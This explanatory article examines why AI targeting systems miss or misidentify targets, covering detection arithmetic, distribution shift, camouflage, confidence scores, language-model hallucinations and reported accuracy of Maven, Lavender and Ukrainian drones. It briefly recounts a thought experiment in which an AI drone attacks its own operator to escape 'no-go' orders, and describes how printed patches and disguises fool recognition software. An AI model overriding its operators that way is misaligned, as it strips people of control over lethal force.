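# Inaccurate AI weapons and whether defence testing and certification would stop them

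## What is poor performance in an AI weapon, and why might existing checks be enough?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search camera, radar and other sensor data for possible targets and to rank them. Some weapons also use it to choose a target or steer towards one. Much of this software relies on machine learning, which means it learns patterns from large sets of examples instead of following rules written by an engineer, as older programs did. It makes mistakes, and a badly designed system can overlook a tank, take a lorry for a missile launcher, or guide a warhead to the wrong building.

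Weapons were inaccurate long before AI, and defence ministries have developed procedures to find faults before a weapon reaches the troops. Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024) work in human factors, the study of how people and technical systems function together. They use the term "sub-optimal performance risk" for the danger that an AI-run combat aircraft does its job badly. In *When tomorrow comes*, they judged that existing procedures can deal with most forms of this risk. If they are right, preventing inaccurate AI weapons depends more on applying those procedures diligently than on creating new kinds of control.

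Poor performance here means that an AI weapon does its intended job badly, for instance by missing targets. It doesn't include pursuing the wrong goal. In 2023, a summary of an aerospace conference described an AI drone that was ordered to destroy surface-to-air missile sites but attacked its own operator, because the operator's "no-go" decisions kept it from its targets. This turned out to be a thought experiment, not a test, as the software developer Simon Willison (2023) recorded on his blog. The imagined drone pursues the wrong goal, but it is good at finding and destroying missile sites, so it would probably pass any trial of accuracy.

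### From detection to impact

Suppose an army is looking for a rocket launcher at the edge of a wood. A drone flies over, and an analyst or a program notices a warm, regular shape among the trees (detection). A person or program then works out that the shape is an enemy launcher (identification) and fixes its position closely enough for a weapon to reach it (location). A commander weighs the target's military value, the civilians nearby and the law, and decides whether to attack (approval). A crew fires (release). The weapon flies to a set of coordinates, or follows an image or radar echo of its target, until it strikes (impact). The sensors, software, people and weapon together make up the targeting system.

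Errors accumulate over the steps of a strike. If detection, identification, location and guidance each succeed 90% of the time, independently of one another, the whole strike succeeds only about 66% of the time. High accuracy in the recognition software alone is therefore weak evidence that the whole weapon performs well.

AI can enter at several of these points. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, object to treating military AI as one technology and sort it by the job it does. In decision support, software proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. Such systems go back to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees; newer ones learn from data. Wood and colleagues describe one product, MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar, acoustic detector data and social media posts, and vision models then pick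 out and track vehicles and buildings. The British Ministry of Defence announced a system called ASGARD in October 2024. According to *Killing By Code*, a briefing by the campaign group Drone Wars, the ministry expects ASGARD to provide "rapid targeting and decision-support to personnel".

AI can also take over for the final approach, which Wood and colleagues call "last mile targeting". In these cases, the weapon has only limited autonomy or has lost contact with its operator. For example, an operator might choose a vehicle on a screen, and the drone would stay locked on to it after jamming cuts the radio link. Navigating to the target area is a different task. When Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases on 1 June 2025, machine-learning algorithms reportedly guided the drones to the target area, according to Law's *Ukraine Just Demonstrated What AGI War Could Look Like*, but that doesn't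 establish who or what picked out the individual bombers.

Autonomous weapon systems leave the most to software. Once activated, they can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A commander still approves a type of target, a place and a period of time in advance, but the software selects which people or objects there to attack.

Who has a chance to catch the software's mistakes depends on its role in the strike. A person can reject a false suggestion from a decision-support system, although people under pressure often accept what a machine proposes. If last-stage guidance switches from a tank to a tractor, the person has already approved the strike and may no longer have a link to the weapon to stop it. An autonomous weapon may attack an object that no person has looked at.

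### Misses, wrong objects and wrong choices

A targeting system can miss a real target. The search software may fail to detect a launcher among trees, or the weapon may land in the next field. In both cases the launcher survives and can fire again.

An AI weapon can also hit the wrong object because its software misidentifies a lorry as a launcher, its coordinates are wrong, or its seeker loses the target in the last seconds and locks on to something else. The causes range from limited training data to enemy decoys.

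An AI weapon can also accurately hit a target that someone chose wrongly. For example, an old target list may still show a building as a headquarters after the staff have moved out and families have moved in. A drone sent to bomb the headquarters would find the correct building but hit civilians.

A wrong object can be hard to tell from a wrong choice, since a commander may well approve a strike on the lorry believing it is a launcher. The difference is whether better recognition or guidance would have prevented the strike. It would have spared the lorry, so that error was a wrong object. The strike on the building was a wrong choice, because only fresher intelligence or a better decision would have saved the families. Testers on a range can count misses and wrong objects, because they parked the vehicles there and know which are real targets, but they learn much less about wrong choices.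 This is also a problem for testing decision-support systems. A program that ranks buildings or people as possible targets does part of the choosing, and testers can't easily set up a range trial in which the right choice is known.

### Counting the errors

To describe how well a system tells targets from everything else, testers need at least three figures. The detection rate is the share of real targets that the system finds. The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it wrongly labels as targets. The share of correct nominations is, of everything the system labels a target, the fraction that is one. Take an invented search area that holds 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them real targets:

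| | Labelled a target | Not labelled a target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Non-targets | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The system detects 90 of the 100 targets, a detection rate of 90%, and wrongly nominates 45 of the 900 other vehicles, a false alarm rate of 5%. Both rates sound respectable, but only 90 of the 135 vehicles it nominates (about 67%) are targets, so one nomination in three is wrong.

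That share can collapse without any change in the software. Keep the 900 non-targets and put only 10 real targets among them. At the same rates the system finds 9 and still raises 45 false alarms, so 9 of its 54 nominations are correct, about 17%. In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *p* the proportion of real targets among all objects, then

share of correct nominations = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

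When *p* is small, false alarms far outnumber correct detections. A trial with many targets on the range will therefore make a system look more accurate than it will be when troops use it where targets are rare.

A high detection rate means little by itself either. Recognition software commonly gives each object a score and labels it a target if the score is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more detections but also more false alarms. A system that labelled all 1,000 vehicles as targets would have a detection rate of 100%, but only 10% of its nominations would be correct.

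The figures count labels rather than strikes. A person may reject many of the 45 false alarms, and a weapon may miss some of the 90 real targets. Filling in the table also requires knowing which vehicles belong in its top row. If the army's list of targets is wrong, software that matches the list perfectly can still send bombs to the wrong people.

### An imagined aircraft

Salmon and colleagues' 2024 study examined an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft controlled by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could learn and apply knowledge across a wide range of fields, whereas present recognition software does one narrow task. Because no such aircraft has been built, there were no accidents to investigate. Salmon and colleagues instead used two methods in which analysts start with a description of a system, suppose a failure at one point after another, and work out what would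 follow.

Work Domain Analysis Broken Nodes is a way of analysing a system by supposing that its functions fail. *Pathways to Failure?*, by Salmon, Lenne and colleagues, illustrates the approach with an earlier analysis of railway level crossings. The analyst describes the system on five levels: its purposes, the values and measures organisations use to judge progress towards them, its general functions, what its physical objects can do, and the objects themselves. Lines connect each item to the items above that it serves and the items below that make it possible. The analyst then supposes that one function fails and follows the lines from it.

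One analyst traced how failures could lead to a collision at a level crossing, and rated each pathway low, medium or high for probability and for criticality. For example, the flashing lights at a crossing without boom gates might fail because there was no money for maintenance and nobody monitored them. Nothing would then alert the driver, and the crossing could fail to keep road users and trains apart. For a combat aircraft, an analyst might suppose that "identify target" fails, then trace the failure up to a consequence, such as a strike on a lorry, and down to a cause, such as a fogged lens.

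The level-crossing study found plausible routes to disaster, including combinations of small failures that a list of human errors would leave out. But it described itself as highly exploratory and recommended a validation study to compare such predictions with later accidents.

The other method, Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork Broken Links, breaks the connections between a system's parts, because accidents are thought to happen mainly when information fails to get through. Stanton and Harvey (2016) introduced it in *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems*, using a Royal Navy exercise in which Hawk jets fly low over the sea to simulate missiles so that ships' crews can practise against them. They used official documents and interviews with an expert to draw three networks: the agents (people, organisations and machines) that communicate, the tasks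 that depend on one another, and the information in use. They then cut 19 links between agents and 12 between tasks, asked what information would go missing each time, and identified 137 risks.

The exercise showed that a higher minimum altitude protected the Hawk pilots but made the jets a poorer imitation of a sea-skimming missile, which left the ships' crews worse prepared for a real one. An analyst could use the same procedure on a targeting system to examine what happens if the link is cut between an officer who knows that families have moved into a building and the staff who keep the target list. The result would be an accurate strike on a wrongly chosen target, even though all the equipment worked. The method can therefore find failures that a test of recognition software would miss. Stanton and Harvey added that analysts cannot know whether such an analysis is exhaustive and would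 be sensible to assume that it is not.

### What "most" and "can" amount to

Using both methods, Salmon and colleagues (2024) identified five categories of risk: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, super-intelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. In *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022) had applied Broken Nodes alone to the same kind of aircraft and described two of these risks: an AGI that pursues its goals at the expense of other values in the system, and an AGI that becomes "super-intelligent", so that humans can no longer manage it. Enfeeblement usually means that people lose skill and initiative because they depend on machines. Over-control, on a plain reading, means control that is too tight.

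The researchers were reassuring only about sub-optimal performance. They concluded that most of the risks they had identified under that heading "can be managed through existing defence design lifecycle processes", which take a weapon from written requirements through design and testing into service. For the other risks, they wanted new controls on AGI developers, within the AGI itself, and in the wider system of people and organisations around it.

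Existing checks may well be enough, because inaccuracy in weapons is an old problem and is easy to observe. A ministry can write a required detection rate into a contract, test the weapon against known targets, and refuse delivery if it falls short. No comparable trial exists for a machine that becomes more capable than its supervisors, and Salmon and colleagues noted that conventional safety management had never dealt with goal alignment or super-intelligence risks. But a risk's familiarity does not by itself show that existing checks are enough. Salmon and colleagues also asked for new controls for over-control and enfeeblement, which they did not count among the unfamiliar risks.

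The conclusion is a judgement based on analysis. Salmon and colleagues studied an imaginary aircraft, so they could not test whether a defence ministry's procedures would stop a faulty weapon. "Most" refers to the number of risks, without accounting for how often each one occurs or how many people it kills, so the minority that escapes existing processes could include the worst. The count also covers only the risks that the analysts identified, and Stanton and Harvey's warning implies that there are others.

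The word "can" leaves the largest gap, because the processes work only if people carry them out, and an army in a hurry may not. The Hawk study suggests how easily an analyst can supply a remedy. Stanton and Harvey paired risks with mitigations, and in the examples they printed, the mitigation is often just the opposite of the failure. Where the risk is that pilots do not know the boundaries for reporting, the remedy is that those boundaries "must be made clear to pilots". That is sensible advice, but it contains no evidence that anyone will follow it or that it will work. A risk can also be "managed" without being removed. British military safety practice, for example, aims to reduce risk only to the point where further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

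It is also uncertain how far a verdict about an AGI aircraft applies to weapons that already exist. Processes good enough for the errors of an AGI may not be good enough for those of simpler software, which can make different mistakes. A program that has learned from a few thousand photographs of launchers might mistake a drainpipe on a lorry for one, while an AGI of the imagined sort might well realise what it is. Wood and colleagues caution that criticism of one type of military AI will not always transfer to another, and the same is presumably true of reassurance. In the 2022 study, Salmon and colleagues found that the most critical risks do not come from poor performance, but they were ranking the dangers of an aircraft with an AGI on board. In a drone whose software only recognises vehicles and steers towards them, poor performance may well be the most serious technical danger left.

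## Why do AI systems miss or misidentify targets?

Developers train recognition software on many pictures labelled "tank", "lorry" and so on. The software is a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The developers then measure accuracy on pictures they held back from training. Nobody gives the network a definition of a tank, so it comes to rely on whatever features separate tanks from lorries in the training pictures, and those features may not separate them on a battlefield.

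### Gaps in the training pictures

Few pictures of military vehicles are public, so developers are tempted to start from civilian ones. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), from European research institutes and defence companies, tested this approach in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*. They ran eight families of publicly available object detectors on 3,316 frames of new footage from France and Norway, which showed tanks, armoured vehicles, cars and people, sometimes behind trees or in snow. Nobody outside the project had access to the footage, so the detectors could not have been trained on it.

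Researchers usually score detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when software finds more of the objects, gives fewer false alarms and draws boxes that fit them more closely. It is not the percentage of vehicles recognised. The best detector scored 29.3. None scored above 10 on a stricter version of the scale for small objects seen from the air. Extra training on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities raised the best detector's score on aerial views from 18.7 to 25.8, but lowered its score on ground-level views from 29.7 to 21.9.

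Some of the shortfall is harmless. A detector could lose marks for drawing its box around a tank's hull when the reference box also included the gun barrel. Liezenga and colleagues also deliberately left out military training data, so their scores are little evidence of how fielded systems perform. The scores do show that civilian pictures are a poor substitute for military data.

More training images don't always prevent misidentification. *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which coalition troops are operating a Soviet-designed T-72 tank. Software whose training data showed T-72s only as enemy vehicles labels it hostile with 89% confidence. The label "T-72" would be correct, but "hostile" is wrong, and more photographs of T-72s would not fix the error because a tank's shape doesn't show who is driving it.

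### When conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the conditions it meets in use. A change in viewing angle is a common source, especially for synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image of the ground from echoes collected as an aircraft moves. The image records how strongly each part of a vehicle reflects towards the sensor. Even a fairly small change of angle can alter which parts reflect most strongly, according to the survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025).

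In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) used radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, taken with the radar looking down at 15°, 30°, 45° or 60°. Shaya trained a network on some of these angles and tested it on the others to measure how much accuracy it lost. Every version was trained on 230 images per vehicle type, regardless of how many angles the images covered.

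| Gap between test angle and nearest training angle | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15° | 57% |
| 30° | 39% |
| 45° | 26% |

Networks trained on images from a single angle reached 83% to 89% accuracy at that angle, where guessing would give 2.5%. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help. With a 15° gap between training and test angles, accuracy was 57.9% with one training angle and 56.3% with three. Shaya did not test whether far more data at every angle would change the result.

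Detectors that use infrared cameras, which record heat, have similar trouble. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained vehicle detectors on three sets of drone footage and tested them on two others. The detector scored 50.8 mean average precision (mAP) on the set that resembled the training footage. It scored 25.6 on the other, which was filmed from 5 to 20 metres up, compared with 40 to 120 metres for typical training footage. The team then used generative AI to turn colour photographs from the new settings into artificial infrared images for training. This raised the scores to 60.1 and 38.4, which were still lower than the scores after training on real infrared images from those settings.

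Heat also varies with the season and the hour. A mine shows up in infrared because it warms and cools at a different rate from the soil, so the same mine can stand out at one hour and fade at another. In *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion*, Gallagher, Oughton and Košecká (2025) laid 21 inert landmines on the ground in Kansas and filmed them by drone after sunrise, at noon and before sunset. They did this in January, when the ground averaged about 0°C, and in May, when it averaged about 30°C. Models trained on footage from both months did 1.8% to 9.6% better than models trained for one season.

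Bad weather mainly makes software miss targets. To isolate its effect, *Beyond Clear Skies* (Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch, 2026) used a game engine to render the same drone on the same flight path in clear air, rain, fog and snow. The detectors' miss rate was 15.8 percentage points higher in snow than in clear air and 12.7 points higher in fog, while the share of wrong detections hardly changed. The images were artificial, though, and real snow also settles on lenses.

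An enemy can cause a shift on purpose by camouflaging its vehicles. Stein, Eker and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage (*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, 2026). When they tested it on seven of those types, it scored 86.6 mAP without camouflage and 56.8 with it. Branches and leaves lowered the score most (to 54.1), followed by netting (60.4). Camouflage designed to work against several kinds of sensor lowered it least (75.4), perhaps because it changes a vehicle's surface more than its outline. The vehicles remained easy to see in these close-up photographs, so the detector mainly struggled to tell one type from another.

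Stein and colleagues recovered part of the lost score by using image-editing AI to add camouflage to the training photographs, which raised it to 69.9. Adding plain black bars instead raised it to 62.6, so some of the benefit came simply from training on partly hidden vehicles. The method depended on how well the editing model could imitate the camouflage. It produced convincing leaves and nets, but its training data probably included little multi-sensor camouflage, and its edits did not improve detection of that type until the team gave it 14 examples. The test was small, with 303 camouflaged photographs and a single detector.

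Enemies can disguise a target so that the software mislabels it rather than misses it. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) studied uncrewed attack boats approaching a site guarded by cameras and radar. Printed patches on the hull, designed to confuse the vision software, hid the boat in up to 29% of attempts but never made it pass as harmless. Physically disguising the boat as a pleasure craft could get it past both the camera and a radar check for the presence of a vessel. Decoys make a harmless object look like a target. An inflatable launcher, for example, has the features that the software learned to associate with real launchers. *Before applying AI to war, we'd better think about its limitations* (The Strategist, 2024) pointed out that software may also learn in peacetime to look for a behaviour that the enemy drops after a few weeks of combat.

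The mix of objects can also change, even if each object looks as it did in training. If real targets become rarer, for instance, a smaller share of nominations will be correct, as in the earlier vehicle count. With 10 targets among 1,000 objects, a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, only about 15% of nominations are correct. A 5% false alarm rate is realistic for some tasks. Reifschneider's best combination of checks, which compared a boat's appearance with its movement, raised false alarms on 4.9% of harmless traffic overall, but on 12.3% of recreational boats. If all 990 harmless objects were recreational boats, as might happen near a marina, and the detection rate stayed at 90%, there would be about 122 false alarms and only 7% of nominations would be correct.

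### Learning the wrong clue

Distribution shift does so much harm partly because software often relies on clues unrelated to the target. A network meant to find soldiers might learn to respond to striped clothing or to people digging. The Strategist gives the example of a farmer digging a drainage ditch, who may look to such software much like a soldier digging a trench.

The main public test for radar recognition, MSTAR, consists of images of ten kinds of military vehicle, and modern networks score about 99% on it. Shaya blanked out a large square in the middle of every image, in both training and testing, which removed the vehicle and left a thin frame of ground. The network still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, because something about the ground differed between vehicle types. Researchers had noticed this in MSTAR as early as 2004, but the details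 of how the images were collected, which might explain it, are not public.

The newer set of 40 civilian vehicles was supposed to be harder because its makers collected it in several kinds of scenery. With the vehicles blanked out, the network still scored 63.3%, against 2.5% for guessing. Pre-training on radar images increased the reliance on backgrounds. A model first trained on about 180,000 of them scored 79.2% on the MSTAR backgrounds alone. On complete images it scored exactly the same as the ordinary network, so that score alone would not have revealed the difference.

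The penalty came when the scenery changed. Shaya trained the network on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil, then tested it in factory, urban and woodland scenes:

| What the network could see | Familiar scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In new scenes the network did better without the background, so the background had been misleading it. But such accidental clues explain only a small part of the drop in accuracy. Even when the images showed only the vehicle and the ground right beside it, accuracy still fell from 94.7% to 30.8%. Trees and buildings also disturb the vehicle's own radar echo. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the dataset, reported no good method for dealing with changes of scene and angle.

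### Confidence scores

Recognition software usually attaches a confidence score to each label. The scores are well calibrated if they match the real success rate, so that about 90% of labels scored 90% are correct. An operator who sees "launcher, 90%" will naturally take it to mean a 90% chance that the object is a launcher.

Many classifiers compute the score by a formula that has no room for "none of these". The network gives each label on its list a raw number *z*. The software raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each *z* and divides each result by the total, so that the scores add up to 100%. Suppose the list contains tank, launcher and lorry, and a picture of a tractor produces raw numbers of 4, 1 and 1. The score for "tank" is then

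*e*⁴ / (*e*⁴ + *e*¹ + *e*¹) ≈ 54.6 / 60.0 ≈ 91%.

The 91% means only that the picture matches the features the network learned for tanks much more closely than those it learned for launchers or lorries. Developers can adjust the scores to match the success rate on a set of test pictures, but the adjusted scores may not match the success rate on other kinds of pictures.

The best-known example is a US Air Force test of an experimental target recognition program. Major General Daniel Simpson described it in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (listed in the Air & Space Forces Magazine news digest of 13 December 2021). The program performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. Simpson, who blamed the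 training data, put its accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent", while its confidence scores implied that it was right 90% of the time.

The 90% was the program's estimate of its own success, and nobody in the report claimed to have measured it, though people often retell the story as one of a 90% accurate system that failed in the field. A later account in Military Times placed the 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test. He did not give the number of images or define accuracy. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell from his account which of them lowered the accuracy. Shaya's results make the angle a plausible cause, since a 45° gap was enough to lower accuracy to about 26%, though on a different task with 40 types of vehicle to tell apart.

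Another of Shaya's experiments shows that a system can seem to work while making such errors on some vehicle types. The network had images of 30 types at the angle used in the test, but had images of the other 10 only from an angle 45° away. It recognised the 30 types 68.6% of the time and the other 10 only 9.0% of the time, which is worse than the 22.4% it achieved when no type had images at the test angle. It misidentified 89.5% of the pictures of the other 10 types as one of the 30, apparently because it had learned to associate the test angle with those 30 types. Shaya counted labels, not confidence scores, so the experiment doesn't show how high the network scored its wrong answers.

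### Between the label and the impact

A correct label is still some way from a hit. Suppose a targeting system detects 90% of targets, identifies 90% of those it detects, locates 95% of those it identifies, and guides a weapon onto 90% of those it locates. The share of targets hit is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 69%.

Unlike the earlier 66% example, this one holds even if the steps affect one another, as they do when the same fog hampers both the search camera and the weapon's seeker, because each rate counts only the targets that got through the step before. But testers have to measure the rates that way. If one team tests detection in fog and another tests the seeker on a clear day, multiplying their figures won't predict the result of any real strike. If camouflage cut identification from 90% to 60%, the system in the example would hit only 46% of targets.

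During last-stage guidance, software has to find the target again in every video frame. A typical tracker predicts where the target should be, searches around that spot and picks the patch that best matches the target's recent appearance. Smoke, a tree or a sharp turn can break the match. The tracker may then lose the target or mistake a similar vehicle nearby for it. Many trackers also update their stored image of the target, so after one false match the software may follow the wrong vehicle without any sign of an error.

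Delay causes misses too. If the guidance works from a picture one second old and makes no allowance for movement, it aims 10 metres behind a lorry travelling at 36 km/h. With a delay of a twentieth of a second, it aims half a metre behind. Improving recognition can add to the delay. When Lenhard and colleagues cut each image into overlapping tiles and searched them separately, their detector missed 43.4% of the smallest drones instead of 73.5%. But processing took more than 50 milliseconds per image instead of 12, and the share of its detections that were wrong rose from 23.5% to 42.6%.

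Even a weapon that follows the right target scatters around its aim point. Engineers describe the scatter by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle that holds half the shots. If errors to the side and errors in range follow the same bell curve with spread *σ*, independently of each other and centred on the aim point, the chance of landing within a distance *R* is 1 − *e*^(−*R*²/2*σ*²). By definition that chance is one half when *R* equals the CEP, which gives CEP² = 2*σ*² ln 2. Putting this back into the formula yields

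chance of landing within *R* = 1 − 2^(−(*R*/CEP)²).

Suppose a warhead must land within 10 metres of a launcher to destroy it. If the warhead's typical error (CEP) is 5 metres, the chance of success is 1 − 2⁻⁴, or about 94%. Doubling the CEP to 10 metres reduces the chance to 50%, and doubling it again reduces it to about 16%.

The formula covers only random scatter. Wrong coordinates or an uncorrected delay shift the centre of the whole pattern. If the coordinates are off by 15 metres, a weapon with a CEP of 5 metres will land most of its shots close together but more than 10 metres from the target.

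### Old records and invented facts

Some errors come from the data given to the targeting system. In March 2026, an apparently American strike on an Iranian elementary school killed at least 175 people, mainly schoolgirls, according to Lawfare. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times investigation, points to ageing target databases and an overlooked note that the site was a school, rather than to the US military's language model, which some people had suspected. If so, the error was in the choice of target, as in the earlier hypothetical bombing of a former headquarters. A program that ranks targets may pass on such an error faster than staff can check it. Some targeting experts hope software will also help catch these errors, for example by comparing target lists with public maps and flagging conflicts for a person to examine.

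Language models can add errors of their own. They write by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, and a likely sentence isn't always true. Suppose an officer asks for a summary of the records on a building, and the records don't mention its present use. The model may write that it is a barracks, because reports about similar buildings often mention one. Researchers call such inventions hallucinations. An analyst can check an image label against the image, but a briefing gives them nothing to check a made-up sentence against unless the model also supplies its sources.

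In the position paper *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, the engineering researcher and former US Navy pilot Missy Cummings (2025) argues that governments should ban generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from any part in controlling weapons until its hallucinations can be predicted. She cites earlier research that found hallucination rates of 28.6% for GPT-4 in scientific writing and 58% for ChatGPT in legal analysis. One system that was given relevant documents still hallucinated in 27.6% of news summaries. These rates come from older models doing civilian work, so they can't be applied to a current military system. But hallucinations have also occurred in military tests, according to the title of The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

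### Which causes a test could reveal

Missing angles, reliance on backgrounds, badly calibrated scores, trackers that jump between vehicles and slow processing are all design faults, present before the weapon leaves the factory. A test could expose any of them if it includes the conditions that trigger them. Shaya's network would have passed a test that used only held-back pictures from the training scenes, where it scored 96.8%, but it scored 22.8% on new scenery. Testers can check for reliance on backgrounds by blanking out the vehicles, which needs only a couple of extra training runs. They can check calibration by grouping the labels by confidence score and counting how many in each group are correct, under both familiar and changed conditions.

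Other causes arise only once troops are using the system. For example, a family may move into a former headquarters after the target list was last updated, a coalition unit may capture a T-72, or an enemy may invent a disguise that the trial didn't include. Testers can feed a system outdated records to see whether it raises a warning, but they can't know which records will be out of date next year. They can also measure its detection and false alarm rates, but a commander still has to guess how rare real targets will be, because that depends on where and when the system is used.

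Hallucinations, in which a model invents facts, are partly predictable. The tendency is a property of the model, so testers can estimate how often it happens on a given kind of question, but they can't predict which answers in the field will be false.

Some changes in use can trigger a warning. The angle of each radar image is known, so Shaya suggests that the system should pass an image to an analyst whenever all its training images of a candidate vehicle were taken from angles too different from the current one. A database can also show when someone last checked an entry. A good disguise provides no similar warning sign, because it makes the picture look ordinary.

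## How accurate have AI targeting systems been in trials and in war?

Armed forces rarely test their targeting systems by changing one condition at a time or publish every error the systems make, as researchers can with their own software. Most of the public accuracy figures come from journalists, who got them from officials, soldiers or manufacturers, often with no explanation of how accuracy was measured.

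### Maven

Project Maven started in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have software label objects in drone video. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the team spent six months on its first product, a recognition program for footage from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones, and sent it to the Middle East that December. A week into combat trials, the program reportedly identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, a figure the magazine took from Defense One.

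The name now covers a much larger product, Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines more than 150 data inputs in one program, suggests targets, and helps staff choose weapons for them. Object recognition is only one part of the system. Another is Anthropic's language model Claude, which scans and summarises documents, according to the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

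The commonly quoted figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times was still relying on these figures in spring 2026, in an article about the war with Iran. The earlier figure of 80% described one program working on one type of drone video, so the drop to 60% does not mean that Maven got worse.

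At face value, Maven got 40 objects in every 100 wrong and analysts got 16 wrong, but "accuracy" could refer to several things. Testers probably showed the software objects that they had already identified and counted how many it named correctly. If so, the 60% is closer to a detection rate, and nobody outside the Pentagon knows how often Maven raised false alarms. The 60% is unlikely to be the share of correct labels across a whole search area, because a program could score higher than that without finding any targets. In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles with 100 targets among them, a program that never labelled anything a target would be right 90% of the time.

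The comparison with analysts also leaves out how well people and software do together, which matters most for a decision-support system. If an analyst checked every label and caught 84% of Maven's mistakes, about 6 wrong labels in 100 would get through instead of 40. That estimate is optimistic, because fog that causes software errors also makes it harder for the analyst to see, and people tend to accept a machine's suggestions. The analyst might also reject some correct labels.

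Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave the US military its first chance to see how Maven performed in a conventional ground war. "This became our laboratory", Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue told the New York Times. The Kyiv Independent summarised the newspaper's report as showing mixed results. Maven processed data ranging from satellite images to Russian soldiers' Instagram posts, and accuracy figures don't measure the benefit of sorting far more material than people could have managed unaided.

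### Lavender

Israel has used several AI systems to choose targets in Gaza, including Habsora ("the Gospel"), which proposes places to bomb, and Lavender, which proposes people. Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University says only around 90% of the targets identified were legitimate military ones (quoted in Küsters and Conradie, *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, a 2026 policy paper).

The accuracy figure for Lavender comes from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers that the magazine +972 published in April 2024. The officers said that staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about nine in ten had links to Hamas. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

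The 90% figure is the share of the system's nominations that were correct, so about 100 of every 1,000 people on such a list would not belong there. The figure does not measure how many militants the system missed, and a check made at one threshold does not establish the accuracy of a list made at a lower one.

Checking a name on a target list is also harder than checking a vehicle on a test range, because intelligence staff have to rely on files. If a file contains the same mistaken phone record that put someone on the list, a reviewer may well confirm the mistake and count it as a correct identification.

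Even a list with no wrong names could lead to strikes that kill mostly civilians. Habsora's recommended targets reportedly included the homes of junior operatives. Küsters and Conradie also cite a Guardian investigation which found that the Israeli military's own data implied that 83% of those killed in Gaza were civilians. That figure covers the whole war, not just strikes that AI proposed. But it is compatible with 90% of nominations being correct, because a missile aimed at a correctly identified man can also kill his family.

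### Automatic targeting in Ukraine

Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones and uses them at the front. He told Military Times that automatic targeting "allows us to capture less than half of the targets" because they are all camouflaged.

His explanation fits the experiment by Stein and colleagues, whose detector lost about a third of its score when vehicles were under camouflage. But "less than half" is a practitioner's estimate, and the article doesn't give the number of flights or define "capture". Matviyuk might mean that the software detects fewer than half of the targets in view, or that it locks on less than half the time after an operator has picked out a target, which would be a fault in guidance rather than detection.

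The effect of a failed capture depends on whether a person is still flying the drone. Aero Center and every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times leave the final decision to strike to an operator. If the software can't pick out a tank under netting, the operator may still spot it on the screen and fly the drone in by hand, whereas an autonomous weapon would miss it.

Manufacturers have reason to exaggerate how well their products work, which makes Matviyuk's unflattering figure more believable. But his company sells drones that keep an operator in charge, so he gains if buyers distrust full autonomy. He still thinks automatic targeting works well in large offensives, where vehicles are out in the open, and Aero Center is developing more of it. His estimate may soon be out of date. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, confirmed in March 2026 that real battlefield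 data is being used to train targeting models in Delta, the country's command-and-control system.

### The school at Minab

In the Iranian school strike mentioned earlier, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran. The provincial governor put the strike at 10.45am, an hour into the operation, according to *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (Amnesty International, 2026). Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 175. At least 123 were children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

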